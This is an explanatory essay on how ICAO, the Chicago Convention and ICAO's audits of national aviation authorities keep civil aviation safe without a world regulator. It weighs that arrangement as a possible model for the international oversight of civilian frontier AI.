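# Aviation safety oversight as a model for AI: ICAO, audits of national regulators and denial of market access

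## How aviation is regulated without a world regulator, and why AI researchers took notice

No world body regulates civil aviation, which covers all flying except by military, customs and police aircraft. The governments of 193 countries agree on common safety rules through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Each government supervises its own airlines. ICAO audits how well governments do this, and any government may turn away airlines from countries that do it badly.

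The idea of treating artificial intelligence the same way entered AI policy in 2023. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a new body, modelled partly on ICAO, to certify national AI oversight. Certified states would refuse AI products from uncertified ones. Whether states can make each other supervise AI properly this way depends a good deal on why the arrangement works for aircraft, to the extent that it does. A single flight shows most of its parts in use.

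### One landing, four governments

Suppose a Kenyan airline flies from Nairobi to Mumbai in an American-designed jet, leased from a company that keeps it on the Irish register. This is not unusual. ICAO (2005), a study of how freer air transport markets affect safety, found that airlines had increasingly used foreign-registered aircraft over two decades. Before the jet lands in Mumbai, authorities in Kenya, the United States and Ireland have each vouched for some part of the flight.

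The United States certified the jet's design. Every state has a national aviation authority that licenses and inspects its airlines, crews and aircraft. The authority in the country of design first checks a new type of aircraft against the certification requirements and issues a type certificate once the type meets them all. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, authorities examine every aspect of design and construction, even where a change looks like an improvement on the minimum standards. But a type certificate covers only the model of aircraft, so India can't use it to judge the condition of the particular jet now taxiing to the gate.

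Ireland is responsible for that. Under the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually known as the Chicago Convention, an aircraft has the nationality of the state that registers it, so this one is Irish even if it rarely visits Ireland. The Irish authority issues its certificate of airworthiness, or validates one from another state, and remains responsible for its airworthiness afterwards. Less obviously, Ireland is also responsible for the pilots' licences. Even if the crew trained and qualified in Nairobi, they can use their licences on this flight only if Ireland issued them or declared them valid, because the jet is Irish.

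Kenya's aviation authority supervises the airline, because even a badly run company can have sound aircraft and licensed pilots. The authority checks how the airline controls its flights, arranges its maintenance and keeps its crews competent. It also issues the air operator certificate that allows the airline to carry paying passengers.

If the airline had registered the jet in Kenya, Kenya would do Ireland's work as well, and it would be clear who was responsible. Splitting the work between two states is legal and often harmless, but ICAO called it a potential area of weakness. Irish inspectors can't easily monitor a jet that almost never returns to Ireland. The two states can agree to transfer Ireland's duties to Kenya, but by March 2005 only 34 states had notified ICAO of any such agreements in force. Some owners also exploit the split by registering aircraft in a country that hardly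 inspects them, a practice known in shipping as using a flag of convenience.

The last state involved is India, which had to agree to the service because no scheduled international flight may enter a state's territory without that state's permission. When the jet lands, Indian officials may search it and inspect the papers it must carry, including the certificate of registration, certificate of airworthiness, crew licences and journey log book. They do not repeat the American design review, the Irish inspection or the Kenyan check of the airline. Accepting another state's certificate or licence without repeating the inspection is called recognition.

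India accepts the paperwork partly because the convention obliges each member state to recognise the others' certificates of airworthiness and crew licences, as long as the requirements behind them are at least as strict as the common minimum standards. Indian aircraft get the same treatment in Nairobi.

India could also do little else. An official who inspects an aircraft for an hour on the tarmac cannot reconstruct years of maintenance and training. ICAO pointed out that an aircraft with a valid certificate of airworthiness may still not be airworthy, because a fault may have developed since the certificate was issued. In 2005 the rules did not require aircraft to carry a copy of the air operator certificate, which would have shown an inspector which state was supposed to supervise the airline. The study suggested making the copy compulsory.

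ICAO describes the system as one of "mutual trust and recognition", but a certificate looks the same whether the authority behind it inspected thoroughly or barely at all. The proviso about minimum standards protects India only if somebody checks whether Ireland and Kenya apply them. When ICAO audited 181 states between March 1999 and July 2004, considerable numbers of them fell short of requirements on licensing, flight operations or airworthiness. Follow-up missions found that significant deficiencies remained in many cases.

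So the landing in Mumbai rests on an arrangement with four parts:

1. Common standards: through ICAO, states agree on minimum rules for aircraft, crews and airlines, so that certificates from different countries mean roughly the same thing.
2. National regulators: each state's aviation authority applies those rules to the airlines, crews and aircraft for which that state is responsible.
3. International audit: ICAO examines the states' systems of oversight, and leaves the inspection of airlines to the states.
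4. Denial of access: a state that does not trust another state's oversight may refuse to let in the airlines which that state supervises.

Neglecting safety oversight starts to cost money when a country's airlines are denied access to foreign markets. A government can live with a poor audit for years, but an airline that loses its foreign routes will complain to its own government at once. Other states decide whether to deny access, which leaves ICAO in a rather odd position for an organisation so central to the system.

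### What ICAO can and cannot do

ICAO's member governments fund and direct it. It does not license airlines, ground aircraft or issue fines. All member governments sit in its Assembly, which elects a Council of 36 states. A permanent staff, the Secretariat, supports their negotiations and convenes the panels and task forces that explore new standards. Industry and civil society groups also take part in that work, but governments adopt the resulting standards.

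The standards ICAO adopts do not override national law. States write them into their own regulations, which airlines must obey. ICAO therefore treats interpreting and implementing its standards as each state's sovereign responsibility, and refers questions about a country's rules to that country's aviation authority. It has also stated that each state decides whether to restrict or prohibit flights over its territory. Impactpool's *ICAO*, a profile of the agency on a recruitment site, describes it as no more an international aviation regulator than Interpol is an international police force.

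In May 2021 Belarus diverted a foreign airliner to Minsk, citing a bomb threat that other governments did not believe. ICAO's Council could meet urgently and call for an investigation. But ICAO could not close Belarusian airspace or impose any other sanction, as Global Issues' *5 things you should know about ICAO, the UN aviation agency* (2021) explained at the time. The European Union closed its own airspace to Belarusian airlines in June.

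The Chicago Convention's procedure for settling disputes between states includes two penalties, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Assembly may suspend the voting power of a state that defaults on its obligations. If the Council decides that an airline is defying a final ruling, every member state undertakes to keep that airline out of its airspace, so the states enforce the ban rather than ICAO.

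ICAO says that sovereign states would never give an international organisation the powers it lacks, and that is probably right. These limits are a large part of the model's appeal to anyone who wants international rules for AI but doubts that the leading AI countries would ever submit to a world regulator.

### What there is to regulate in AI, and who does it

The proposals mainly concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models near the limit of current capability that can pose risks to public safety. Trager and colleagues likewise define them by their training on broad data, which makes them useful across many tasks, and by capabilities sufficient to endanger the public. The models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are familiar examples. A model consists largely of its weights, the many numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model performs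 well.

People get access to a frontier model in one of two ways. Usually the developer keeps the weights on computers it controls and offers an online service, which people use through a website, an app or an interface for other software (an API). The developer can then monitor what users do and cut them off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Either way, the model is available across the world almost immediately, whereas the jet from Nairobi has to land at an airport where officials are waiting for it.

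A national AI regulator is a public body with legal power to set or enforce requirements on those who develop or supply AI in its jurisdiction. At the end of 2026, quite different kinds of body do all or part of this work in the main jurisdictions. In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, and national authorities deal with most other AI systems. The United States has no single AI regulator. The Commerce Department controls exports and houses a centre that tests models, while sector agencies apply existing law. In September 2026 President Trump and several top executives reached an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute is a government research body that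 tests models but cannot forbid their release, and existing regulators cover AI within their own sectors. China gives the leading role to its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. Companies must register many generative AI services with it before offering them to the public.

All of this concerns civilian AI, just as the Chicago Convention leaves out military aircraft. Trager and colleagues exclude AI that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services, arguing that arms control will be slower and harder. National law tends to make similar exceptions. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points to the AI Act's exclusion of systems for exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes, and found comparable exclusions recurring across its sample.

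Trager, Kreps and Harack argue in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that purely national and regional approaches will fall short, because AI can cause harm outside the country where it was built and because its supply chains span many countries. Aviation had the same difficulty, since a badly maintained aircraft can crash in another country. Its solution leaves domestic regulators to deal with companies, which matters to governments that do not want foreign inspectors inside their leading AI laboratories.

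Interest in an international AI body has grown since 2023, but there is little agreement on what it should do. In July 2026 China announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which President Xi Jinping described as an answer to the call of the Global South. *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (People's Daily, 2026) presents it as the first intergovernmental organisation of its kind. In September more than 30 mostly European countries, led by Finland and Norway, called for mandatory testing of frontier models before deployment, independent evaluation and common standards. They also proposed exploring a new institution that could set standards and enable verification. In November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to establish a multilateral framework with independent oversight by 2027.

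Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, calls the testing and evaluation in the September proposal essential but has doubts about the central body. He prefers the way the Internet developed, with separate organisations handling separate functions and common standards connecting them. Aviation falls between these two models. Nearly every state sets standards and undergoes audit through one organisation, ICAO, but ICAO has no authority over airlines.

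Komaitis also argues that too few public institutions can test frontier AI independently, and that governments risk depending on the companies they regulate for the evidence they need to regulate them. In aviation, states recognise each other's certificates on the assumption that the issuing authority has, at least in principle, inspectors who can examine the aircraft. If an AI regulator has to take the developer's word for what a model can do, other states gain little by recognising its approval.

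## How the Chicago Convention turns common standards into national duties

A government can keep a foreign airline out without ICAO's help. Under Article 1 of the *Convention on International Civil Aviation*, every state has complete and exclusive sovereignty over the airspace above its territory. The scheduled flight from Nairobi therefore needed India's permission, as Article 6 requires. Article 5 lets private trips, charters and other unscheduled flights cross a country or stop there to refuel without asking first, although that country can order them to land.

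The governments that met in Chicago in 1944 already had a way to punish countries with unsafe airlines, but they needed a reason not to use their sovereign powers to the full. A state could insist on inspecting every foreign aircraft and examining every foreign pilot itself, but international air travel would hardly function if states did this. The convention had to get states to accept each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licences without forcing them to accept worthless ones.

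### The duty to recognise, and its condition

Articles 31 and 32 set out Ireland's duties towards the jet and its pilots, and Article 83 bis, added later, allows states to transfer such duties by agreement. Article 33 requires India to recognise the Irish papers only if the requirements behind them are "equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the convention.

Most of the system depends on that condition. If Ireland's airworthiness requirements fell below ICAO's minimum, neither India nor any other country would have to accept the Irish certificate on the jet from Nairobi. Even a government with no interest in ICAO wants its aircraft to be able to land abroad, so it has a reason to meet the minimum. The condition also limits what the country of arrival can demand. India cannot reject Irish certificates merely because its own rules are stricter, so no state can require more than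 the common minimum from another for these documents.

Under Article 39, an authority that certifies an aircraft or licenses a pilot below an international standard must attach a complete list of the failings to the certificate or licence. Under Article 40, aircraft and pilots with papers marked in this way lose their automatic acceptance abroad and may fly internationally only with the permission of each state they enter. The weak point is that the authority that certified the aircraft also writes the list of its defects.

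Read literally, Article 33 sets a condition on a state's requirements but not on the work of its inspectors, so a government could copy ICAO's rules into law, hire nobody to enforce them and still meet the condition. Recognition can also go wrong when the issuing authority is strong, as the Boeing 737 MAX showed. The article doesn't specify who judges a state's requirements, so India decides for itself whether Irish requirements are good enough, and Ireland can dispute the answer.

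Recognition doesn't give an airline the right to fly a route. India may refuse a Kenyan airline permission for commercial reasons even if the airline's papers are in order. Article 32 also makes one exception to recognition: for flights over its own territory, a state may refuse to recognise licences that its own citizens obtained from another state. An Indian pilot who fails the Indian examination therefore can't count on being allowed to fly in India with a licence from a country where the examination is easier.

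### How ICAO makes a Standard

ICAO adopts the minimum standards as annexes to the treaty. Article 37 lists their subjects, from airworthiness and crew licensing to maps and log books, and allows ICAO to add other matters that affect safety. ICAO now manages more than 12,000 Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs) across 19 annexes and six sets of more detailed procedures.

ICAO considers it necessary for all states to apply a Standard uniformly, but only desirable for them to do so with a Recommended Practice. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* reproduces an example of each from Annex 19, on safety management. Under the Standard, states "shall" establish authorities with sufficient qualified staff and adequate money. Under the Recommended Practice, they "should" take steps such as offering suitable pay to recruit and keep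 those staff. A state that has too few inspectors because it pays them badly is therefore in breach of the Standard, although ICAO only recommends suitable pay.

Proposals for new standards and recommended practices (SARPs) come from accident investigators, individual states, regional bodies, industry and ICAO's own Assembly, according to *The making of a new ICAO Standard*, an article in ICAO's magazine *Uniting Aviation*. Once ICAO adds a subject to its work programme, a panel of experts from governments and industry drafts a text. The draft then goes to the Air Navigation Commission, ICAO's main technical body. Governments nominate the commissioners and the Council appoints them, but ICAO expects them to act independently rather than for their own countries. The commission has recommended the SARPs in 17 of the Chicago Convention's 19 annexes.

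The commission reviews the draft and sends it to states and industry. Under an Assembly resolution, states should have at least three months to comment. After revising the text, the commission passes it to the Council with an assessment of its likely effects and a plan for putting it into practice. Article 90 requires a two-thirds vote of the Council for adoption. The Council settles most other business by consensus, according to the European Commission's *Report on the application of Council Decision (EU) 2023/746* (2025). Votes on SARPs normally come at the winter session, between January and March.

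ICAO then submits the adopted text to every member state. It takes effect within three months, or after a longer period if the Council sets one, unless a majority of the 193 members (at least 97) register their disapproval. A government that does nothing has effectively agreed, so the inattention that delays many treaties helps these rules take effect.

ICAO also sets an applicability date for the new text, which gives states time to change their own law, but this work tends to run late. In March 2024 the Council adopted amendments to Annex 4, on aeronautical charts, and Annex 15, on aeronautical information, to apply from 28 November. The European Union, which writes much of its members' aviation safety law, expected to have matching rules ready, but its aviation safety agency fell behind. With a few weeks left, the European Commission asked EU governments to agree to notify ICAO that European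 law would temporarily differ. The governments agreed three weeks after the applicability date.

The EU has a specialised agency and a set procedure for this work, but many states have much less. ICAO found in its report on 2022 to 2024 that a third of member states struggled to establish comprehensive procedures for updating their aviation laws or regulations on time. Some procedures lacked realistic timetables or left out the lawyers and engineers they needed, and many authorities had too few people qualified to write rules.

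### Who sits on the Council

Article 50 requires the Assembly to give adequate representation on the Council to three groups of states: those of chief importance in air transport, those that contribute most to facilities for international flights, and others whose election ensures that every major region has a seat. The first Council had 21 members. ICAO's *Council States 2025-2028* lists the 36 that the Assembly elected in 2025. Ten belong to the first group, including the United States, China, Japan and Britain. Twelve belong to the second, including India and Singapore, and 14 to the third.

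The Council has since grown to 40. States signed an amendment to enlarge it in October 2016, but the amendment needed 128 ratifications, and ICAO received the 128th, from Ecuador, on 12 June 2026. On 20 November an extraordinary session of the Assembly, in which every state has one vote, filled the four new seats. Ethiopia and Türkiye won with 133 votes each, followed by Oman with 125 and Indonesia with 110, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* (2026). The Council serves until the next election, in 2028. A parallel amendment enlarged the Air Navigation Commission from 19 members to 21.

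Adopting a Standard now takes 27 votes, so even if all ten states of chief importance opposed one, the other 30 could still pass it. However, any state may notify ICAO that it will not follow a particular Standard. The leading AI powers seem unlikely to accept a similar voting rule without a way to opt out.

### How long it takes

Adding four seats took almost ten years because it required amending the treaty itself. Annexes change much faster. ICAO estimates that a change typically takes about two years from first proposal to adoption, though it can take more or less time. The amendments adopted in March 2024 applied eight months later. At that pace, a Standard reaches the people who must follow it a little under three years after it is first proposed, if national law is ready.

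The Council can skip consulting member states when it considers a matter urgent, but it must still give them the chance to disapprove. To limit the pace of change, ICAO holds that no annex should be amended more than once in a calendar year, but the Assembly has acknowledged that many states still struggle to keep up.

Industry has a different complaint about the process. The 2022 paper *Phased Approach for SARPs Applicability* described it as unchanged since the early 1950s except for longer deadlines. The paper came from ICCAIA, CANSO, IATA, IFALPA and IFATCA, which represent aircraft manufacturers, air traffic services, airlines, pilots and controllers. Even the longer deadlines were often too short, and industry had to ask for more time, in some cases more than once, to replace halon in fire extinguishers, introduce 25-hour cockpit voice recorders and fit equipment that tracks an aircraft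 in distress. The five bodies wanted checkpoints so that ICAO could move an unrealistic date before it passed. They had an interest in later deadlines, but ICAO's governing bodies had already called for midpoint checks. In 2024 ICAO presented plans for a standardization roadmap, intended partly to make the timing of new standards more predictable.

Some of this delay comes from designing, certifying and installing new parts across the world's aircraft, and would not carry over to AI. But drafting, consulting and voting take up most of the two years before adoption, and an AI body with a similar membership would have to do all three. Developers release new frontier models every few months, so a Standard that prescribed particular tests could be out of date before the vote.

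ICAO gets around this by keeping SARPs general and putting technical specifications, as far as possible, in separate documents, which the Council may change without consulting states. An AI body could do the same. It might find it harder to follow the Assembly's instruction that SARPs consist of "broad, mature and stable provisions", because little about testing frontier models is mature or stable yet.

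### The treaty's own penalties

The convention provides for sanctions, but only at the end of a dispute between governments. Under Article 84 the states concerned must first try to negotiate. If they fail, any of them can take the case to the Council, which decides it without the parties' votes. The loser has 60 days to appeal to an arbitral tribunal or the International Court of Justice. Under Article 86 an appeal normally suspends the decision, but a finding against an airline stays in force during the appeal unless the Council decides otherwise.

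The two penalties, a ban on a defiant airline (Article 87) and the suspension of a state's votes (Article 88), apply only after all this. The Assembly may separately suspend a state's votes for not paying its dues (Article 62).

States have brought only a handful of disputes to the Council in this way, and most were settled or lapsed. The Council first ruled on the merits of one in May 2025, when it upheld a complaint by Australia and the Netherlands against Russia over the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in 2014. Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice. It seems that the Assembly has never suspended a state's voting power under Article 88, and that no state has closed its airspace to an airline under Article 87.

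States have more readily used elections to show disapproval. Russia lost its Council seat in 2022, after its invasion of Ukraine, and is not among the 40 members listed in *Ethiopia, Indonesia, Oman and Türkiye elected to ICAO Council* (Thome, 2026).

None of this does much about a country that merely inspects its airlines badly. Another government would have to open a formal dispute and argue it for years, when it could simply refuse the airline permission to land.

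### Opting out of a Standard

A state can decline to follow a Standard without breaking the treaty. Under Article 38, a government that finds it impracticable to comply, or thinks it needs a different rule, must notify ICAO of the difference immediately. When a Standard is amended, the government has 60 days from the amendment's adoption to give notice or say what it proposes to do, though in practice ICAO sets deadlines for notification. ICAO then informs all other states, but the government does not need anyone's approval. Under Article 12, ICAO's rules of flight apply exactly as written only over the high seas, where no state is sovereign.

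A filed difference need not mean lower safety. ICAO sorts differences into three categories. The first covers national rules that are more demanding than ICAO's, as the European Commission (2025) pointed out in a proposal on notifying differences. The second covers rules that differ in character or reach the same end by other means. Only the third covers rules that are less protective or not yet in place. The number of differences a country files is therefore a poor measure of how safe its aviation is. The duty in Article 38 applies only to Standards, although ICAO urges states to report differences from Recommended Practices too. When the Commission included some Recommended Practices in its late notification of 2024, EU governments took them out.

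Reporting of differences is patchy. ICAO found that just over 60 per cent of audited states have an effective system for identifying differences and notifying ICAO. Eighty per cent have difficulty identifying their significant differences and publishing them in the national handbook that airlines and pilots consult. In 2018 ICAO reported that it had received fewer than 50 responses to its letters about amendments to Annex 9, which deals with border formalities, and that it did not know whether many states had implemented most of that annex. These figures don't measure how many differences go unreported, or how many of those matter for safety.

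The opt-out has drawbacks. A government can vote for a Standard in the Council and then exempt itself, and manufacturers have to build to rules that differ between countries. Industry bodies complained in 2022 that some states were filing differences simply because they expected to miss the applicability date.

Without the right to opt out, though, the convention might have had far fewer members. Panama signed only on the understanding that the technical annexes were recommendations and not binding obligations. Majority voting is also much easier to accept when outvoted states can opt out of a particular rule. If every Standard had bound every state, governments would probably have insisted on unanimity, which would have led to weaker Standards or none.

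Under Article 33, if a state files a difference that puts its licensing rules below the minimum standard, other states no longer have to recognise its licences. The state can remain in ICAO, but its airlines may suffer as a result.

Other governments can act on a difference between a state's rules and the ICAO standards only if they know about it. A state that files a weaker rule gives them grounds to turn its aircraft away, while a state that stays silent, or has never compared its rules with the annexes, keeps its recognition. Unfiled differences are probably the bigger danger, and the only way to find them is to examine the state's laws and its inspectors' work.

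## How ICAO audits national aviation authorities

For its first fifty years, ICAO mostly took governments' word for how well they applied its rules. This was hard to defend by the 1990s, because accidents had been increasing since the late 1980s and growing traffic seemed likely to cause more. At ICAO's 1992 Assembly, states worried that some governments seemed unable to supervise their own aviation, according to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*, a short profile of the audits. That year the United States began to assess foreign aviation authorities itself. Governments that disliked this probably found ICAO's auditors easier to accept, because they had a vote in ICAO.

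ICAO says it began its own checks in March 1996. At first it assessed only states that asked and kept the results confidential, so a government could avoid scrutiny by not asking. In 1997 the heads of national aviation authorities called for regular, compulsory audits. ICAO's Assembly agreed the next year, and ICAO launched the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP) on 1 January 1999. The audits are compulsory in that each state signs a memorandum of understanding obliging it to supply information and correct its failings, but ICAO cannot force a government to admit its auditors.

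The first auditors examined personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, the three subjects covered by the certificates for the flight from Nairobi. In 2005 ICAO added accident investigation, aerodromes and air navigation services, which include air traffic control, charts and radio beacons. Until 2010 it audited the states in a six-year cycle, so a failing authority could wait as long for a visit as an excellent one. In January 2013, after a two-year transition, ICAO moved to continuous monitoring. It now collects information about all states through an online system and uses it to decide where to send auditors.

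Other governments could read the full audit reports on a secure site before the public saw much of them. By 2008 states had agreed to some public disclosure, but each could choose to publish either its whole report or a one-page chart (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). Today anyone can compare states' scores by technical area on ICAO's website, but only governments can see the detailed findings.

### What the auditors look for

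ICAO expects a national oversight system to have eight parts, which it calls critical elements. The table gives the average score for each element in 2014 and 2024, from ICAO's results for 159 states. Scores are the percentage of relevant audit questions that states answered satisfactorily.

| Critical element | What ICAO expects of the state | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Legislation | An aviation law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records | 73.9 | 78.3 |
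| 2. Regulations | Detailed rules that conform to ICAO's annexes | 65.8 | 74.9 |
| 3. State system and functions | An authority with clear duties, enough staff and enough money | 60.8 | 72.6 |
| 4. Qualified technical staff | Minimum qualifications and continuing training | 48.5 | 63.2 |
| 5. Guidance and tools | Manuals, procedures, equipment and safety information for inspectors | 63.8 | 71.7 |
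| 6. Licensing and certification | Checks on people and companies before they start work | 69.4 | 74.0 |
| 7. Surveillance | Continuing inspection of those who already hold a licence or certificate | 58.6 | 63.1 |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Timely action, including penalties, to correct known problems | 55.1 | 57.1 |

Elements 1 to 5 cover the oversight system a state has to set up, and elements 6 to 8 cover how the state uses it. A government can meet much of the first five by passing laws, hiring people and writing manuals. To meet the last three, its inspectors have to visit airlines, find faults and get them fixed.

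Auditors look for these elements in eight areas: legislation, the organisation of the authority, personnel licensing, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services and aerodromes. Every audit question belongs to one element and one area. For example, a question about whether inspectors keep checking airlines after certifying them belongs to the surveillance element and the aircraft operations area. The newest edition of the questions adds a ninth area, the state's programme for identifying and managing safety risks.

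### An audit from start to finish

ICAO plans its visits each year by considering earlier results, the amount of aviation in each state and progress on known failings, and it tries to keep a balance between regions. Its auditors also visit powerful states, and spent two weeks in China in April 2024 and two weeks in the United States that July. The Air Current reported that they raised no Significant Safety Concern, ICAO's most serious warning, about the American authority. The countries with the largest aviation industries let outsiders examine their regulators, which matters for anyone hoping to audit AI regulators.

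Before the visit, the state completes a questionnaire about its aviation, assesses itself against the audit questions and uploads evidence. ICAO uses this material to decide how long the audit should last and how many auditors to send. A full audit usually takes about two weeks. ICAO doesn't have enough staff of its own, so it borrows experts from governments, which means many auditors work for authorities that ICAO also audits. At the end of 2024 it listed 114 qualified auditors, and 31 states and the EU's aviation safety agency had lent people for short periods.

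The auditors use standard questions. The 2020 edition had 790, and ICAO's *USOAP CMA Protocol Questions* (2026) gives 851 for the 2024 edition, which applies to audits that began after 1 July 2025. New questions on safety management came into use only in August 2026.

Each audit question comes with a note of the evidence to examine. One asks whether a state's aerodrome inspectors meet the state's own minimum qualifications, and the auditor checks a sample of recruitment files against those requirements. Another asks whether the authority has enough inspectors, and the auditor looks at how the authority calculated the number it needs, which specialists it has and whether it completes all its work. Auditors also visit airports and companies to see whether the authority's rules have any effect there, but the result counts for or against the state rather than the airport or company.

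Auditors mark a question satisfactory only if the state shows that it has done everything the question requires, so partial compliance or weak evidence counts as failure. They leave out questions that don't apply, such as those about clearing snow in a country that never has any.

States can read the audit questions and the lists of evidence in advance. This is fair and helps a weak authority see what to work on, but it also encourages authorities to prepare for the audit rather than for the work of overseeing safety. In air navigation, ICAO found that authorities often write their inspectors' guidance to mirror the audit questions. This guidance satisfies an auditor but doesn't make clear what inspectors should verify or how.

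Every audit question marked unsatisfactory produces a finding, and the state must respond with a corrective action plan specifying who will do what and by when. ICAO reviews the plan and follows progress online. If the remedy is a new law or procedure, ICAO staff can usually check the documents from Montreal. If it involves inspectors' work, ICAO generally sends a team to observe that work on what it calls a validation mission. According to *Insight* (2026), the programme's newsletter, ICAO identified 2,862 findings in 2025, almost three times the 985 it closed. Most of the closed findings probably dated from earlier years, so these figures don't give a success rate.

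### How ICAO calculates the score

The effective implementation score is a simple percentage:

score = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

If 700 questions apply to a state and it answers 490 satisfactorily, its score is 490 ÷ 700 × 100, or 70 per cent.

Every question counts equally, so in this example each is worth a seventh of a percentage point, whether it concerns the number of aerodrome inspectors or the identity cards they carry. ICAO asked a group of experts to review the programme. The experts, whose recommendations appear in ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA*, objected that some questions matter much more to safety than others, and that even significant gaps may be "averaged out" in the overall score.

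One proposal is to mark roughly a fifth to a quarter of the audit questions as priorities. Failing these questions suggests that a state can't find or fix dangerous problems. Suppose 160 of the 700 questions are priorities. One state answers 144 of them satisfactorily and another only 64, but the second does better on the rest, so both finish with 490 satisfactory answers, or 70 per cent. On the priority questions alone, the first scores 90 per cent and the second 40 per cent.

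ICAO now calculates one score for the priority questions and another for elements 6 to 8, which the experts considered more closely related to safe operations. Both scores appear on an online dashboard for governments. The public viewer shows scores by technical area, which wouldn't necessarily distinguish the two states in the example.

The areas also carry very different weights. In the 2020 edition, airworthiness had 186 of the 790 questions, while the organisation of the authority, including its staffing and funding, had 13. Some airworthiness questions do not apply to a country that designs and builds no aircraft, but the imbalance is still large. States also scored best in airworthiness in 2024, averaging 82.5 per cent.

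Scores also go out of date. ICAO carried out 36 full audits between 2022 and 2024. At that rate, it would take about 16 years to re-audit the 187 states it has audited at least once. Validation missions and shorter audits update parts of a score in between, but a state's answer to a particular question could easily be ten years old. The official in charge of the programme said in July 2026 that ICAO needed to explore time limits for old results, though it had not yet decided on any.

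### How well states do

Across the 159 states with results under continuous monitoring, the average score rose from 62.47 per cent in 2014 to 68.67 per cent in 2024. A paper from the Council to the Assembly, ICAO (2025), gives 67.71 per cent for the same date, possibly because it covers all 187 audited states. ICAO reported an average of 69 per cent for 2025 and called it an improvement. That is more than a point above the lower 2024 figure, but the higher one also rounds to 69, so the average may not have risen.

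Since 2014, scores for elements 1 to 5, which a state sets up, have risen by an average of 9.6 points, compared with 3.7 points for elements 6 to 8. The weakest element in 2024 was resolving safety issues, at 57.1 per cent, up two points in ten years. Surveillance was second weakest, at 63.1 per cent, just below qualified staff. The contrast is sharpest in western and central Africa, where states averaged almost 83 per cent for legislation, above the world average, but 36 per cent for resolving safety issues.

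Forty-five per cent of states have no complete programme for checking that airlines continue to follow the rules after certification. About 40 per cent lack procedures for gradually increasing the penalties when an airline fails to correct known faults in time. ICAO considers the shortage of qualified staff the main obstacle to effective oversight. Forty-five per cent of states don't ensure that their authorities can recruit and keep enough technical staff, partly because aviation companies pay better.

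Some countries have no score. By the end of 2024, ICAO had never audited Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu or Yemen. It had examined Afghanistan and Iraq only on paper, which does not produce a score. The 187 states it has audited oversee 99 per cent of international air traffic, so the gaps matter mainly to people who fly to the missing countries.

Postponements are a bigger worry because they let a state delay a visit that ICAO has good reason to make. States postponed ten activities between 2022 and 2024 and another seven in 2025, when ICAO completed only 20. Requests often arrive too late for another state to take the slot. ICAO now asks for at least 120 days' notice and invites states that give less to repay costs it can't recover. If a state keeps postponing an audit, ICAO can demand documents instead and, if appropriate, then raise a Significant Safety Concern.

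### Correcting the failures

Nigeria's score rose after its government acted on ICAO's findings. ICAO audited the country from 30 August to 11 September 2023 and gave it 70.12 per cent, a little above the world average. The authorities then analysed the causes of the failures and drew up corrective plans. ICAO returned to Abuja for a validation mission from 15 to 22 April 2026, after which the score was 91.45 per cent, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). If about the same number of questions applied both times, Nigeria corrected roughly seven in ten of its failures in under three years.

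Nigeria's new score of 91.45 per cent is good evidence that it fixed many known problems, but weaker evidence that everything that worked in 2023 still does. A validation mission reviews questions that a state previously failed, so it can raise the score but will rarely lower it. In a full audit, auditors also recheck questions that the state once passed, and they find that it now fails some of them. Of 46 full audits between 2013 and 2017, 27 lowered the state's score and 17 raised it.

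Some authorities need help to get this far. Between 2022 and 2024 ICAO held 14 workshops on the audits, attended by 490 people from 150 states. It also trains national staff and uses audit results to decide where to direct technical assistance. Very small states may never have enough aviation to justify a full team of specialists, so ICAO encourages them to share one. Five Caribbean countries, including Grenada and Saint Lucia, delegate oversight work to the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority, and ICAO's validation missions to that body cover all five.

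Kenya and its neighbours have a similar agency, which ICAO assessed in October 2024 under a separate programme. Assessment under that programme is voluntary, and the regional bodies that request it pay for it. States that delegate work to a regional body remain responsible for the result, so they still need enough competent staff of their own to deal with that body and understand what it tells them.

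This help has limits. Training an inspector does little for an authority if an airline then hires the inspector at a higher salary, and workshops don't give an authority a reliable budget. About 35 per cent of states have no effective arrangement for funding their oversight bodies adequately. ICAO's own audit programme increasingly depends on voluntary contributions of money and staff.

### Significant Safety Concerns

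ICAO raises a Significant Safety Concern when a failure is too dangerous to leave to an ordinary corrective plan. This applies when a state allows the holder of a licence, certificate or other approval to keep using it without meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO's Council approved the procedure in 2006.

An auditor who finds evidence of such a risk tells the government straight away, so that it can start correcting the problem. As Singh explains in *Discussions on SSC and CAP*, a presentation for ICAO's Asia and Pacific office, a committee then has 15 days to confirm or dismiss the concern. If the committee confirms it, the state has 15 days to reply with evidence. If the reply is not good enough, ICAO notifies all member states. A concern that remains unresolved after 90 days also goes on ICAO's public website. ICAO removes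 the notice as soon as the state satisfies the committee that it has dealt with the risk, which a validation mission may check on site.

Singh describes a state whose rules required test flights every six or twelve months to check the radio aids that guide aircraft to airports. Nobody had calibrated these aids at two of its airports since 2019, and the state had brought a new beacon into service at an international airport without a test flight. ICAO recommended that the state suspend the aids used by international flights until it had tested them. In another case, a foreign airline designed the approach routes to a runway in 2013 and strongly advised the authority to survey the obstacles around the airport. The authority published the routes but never did the survey.

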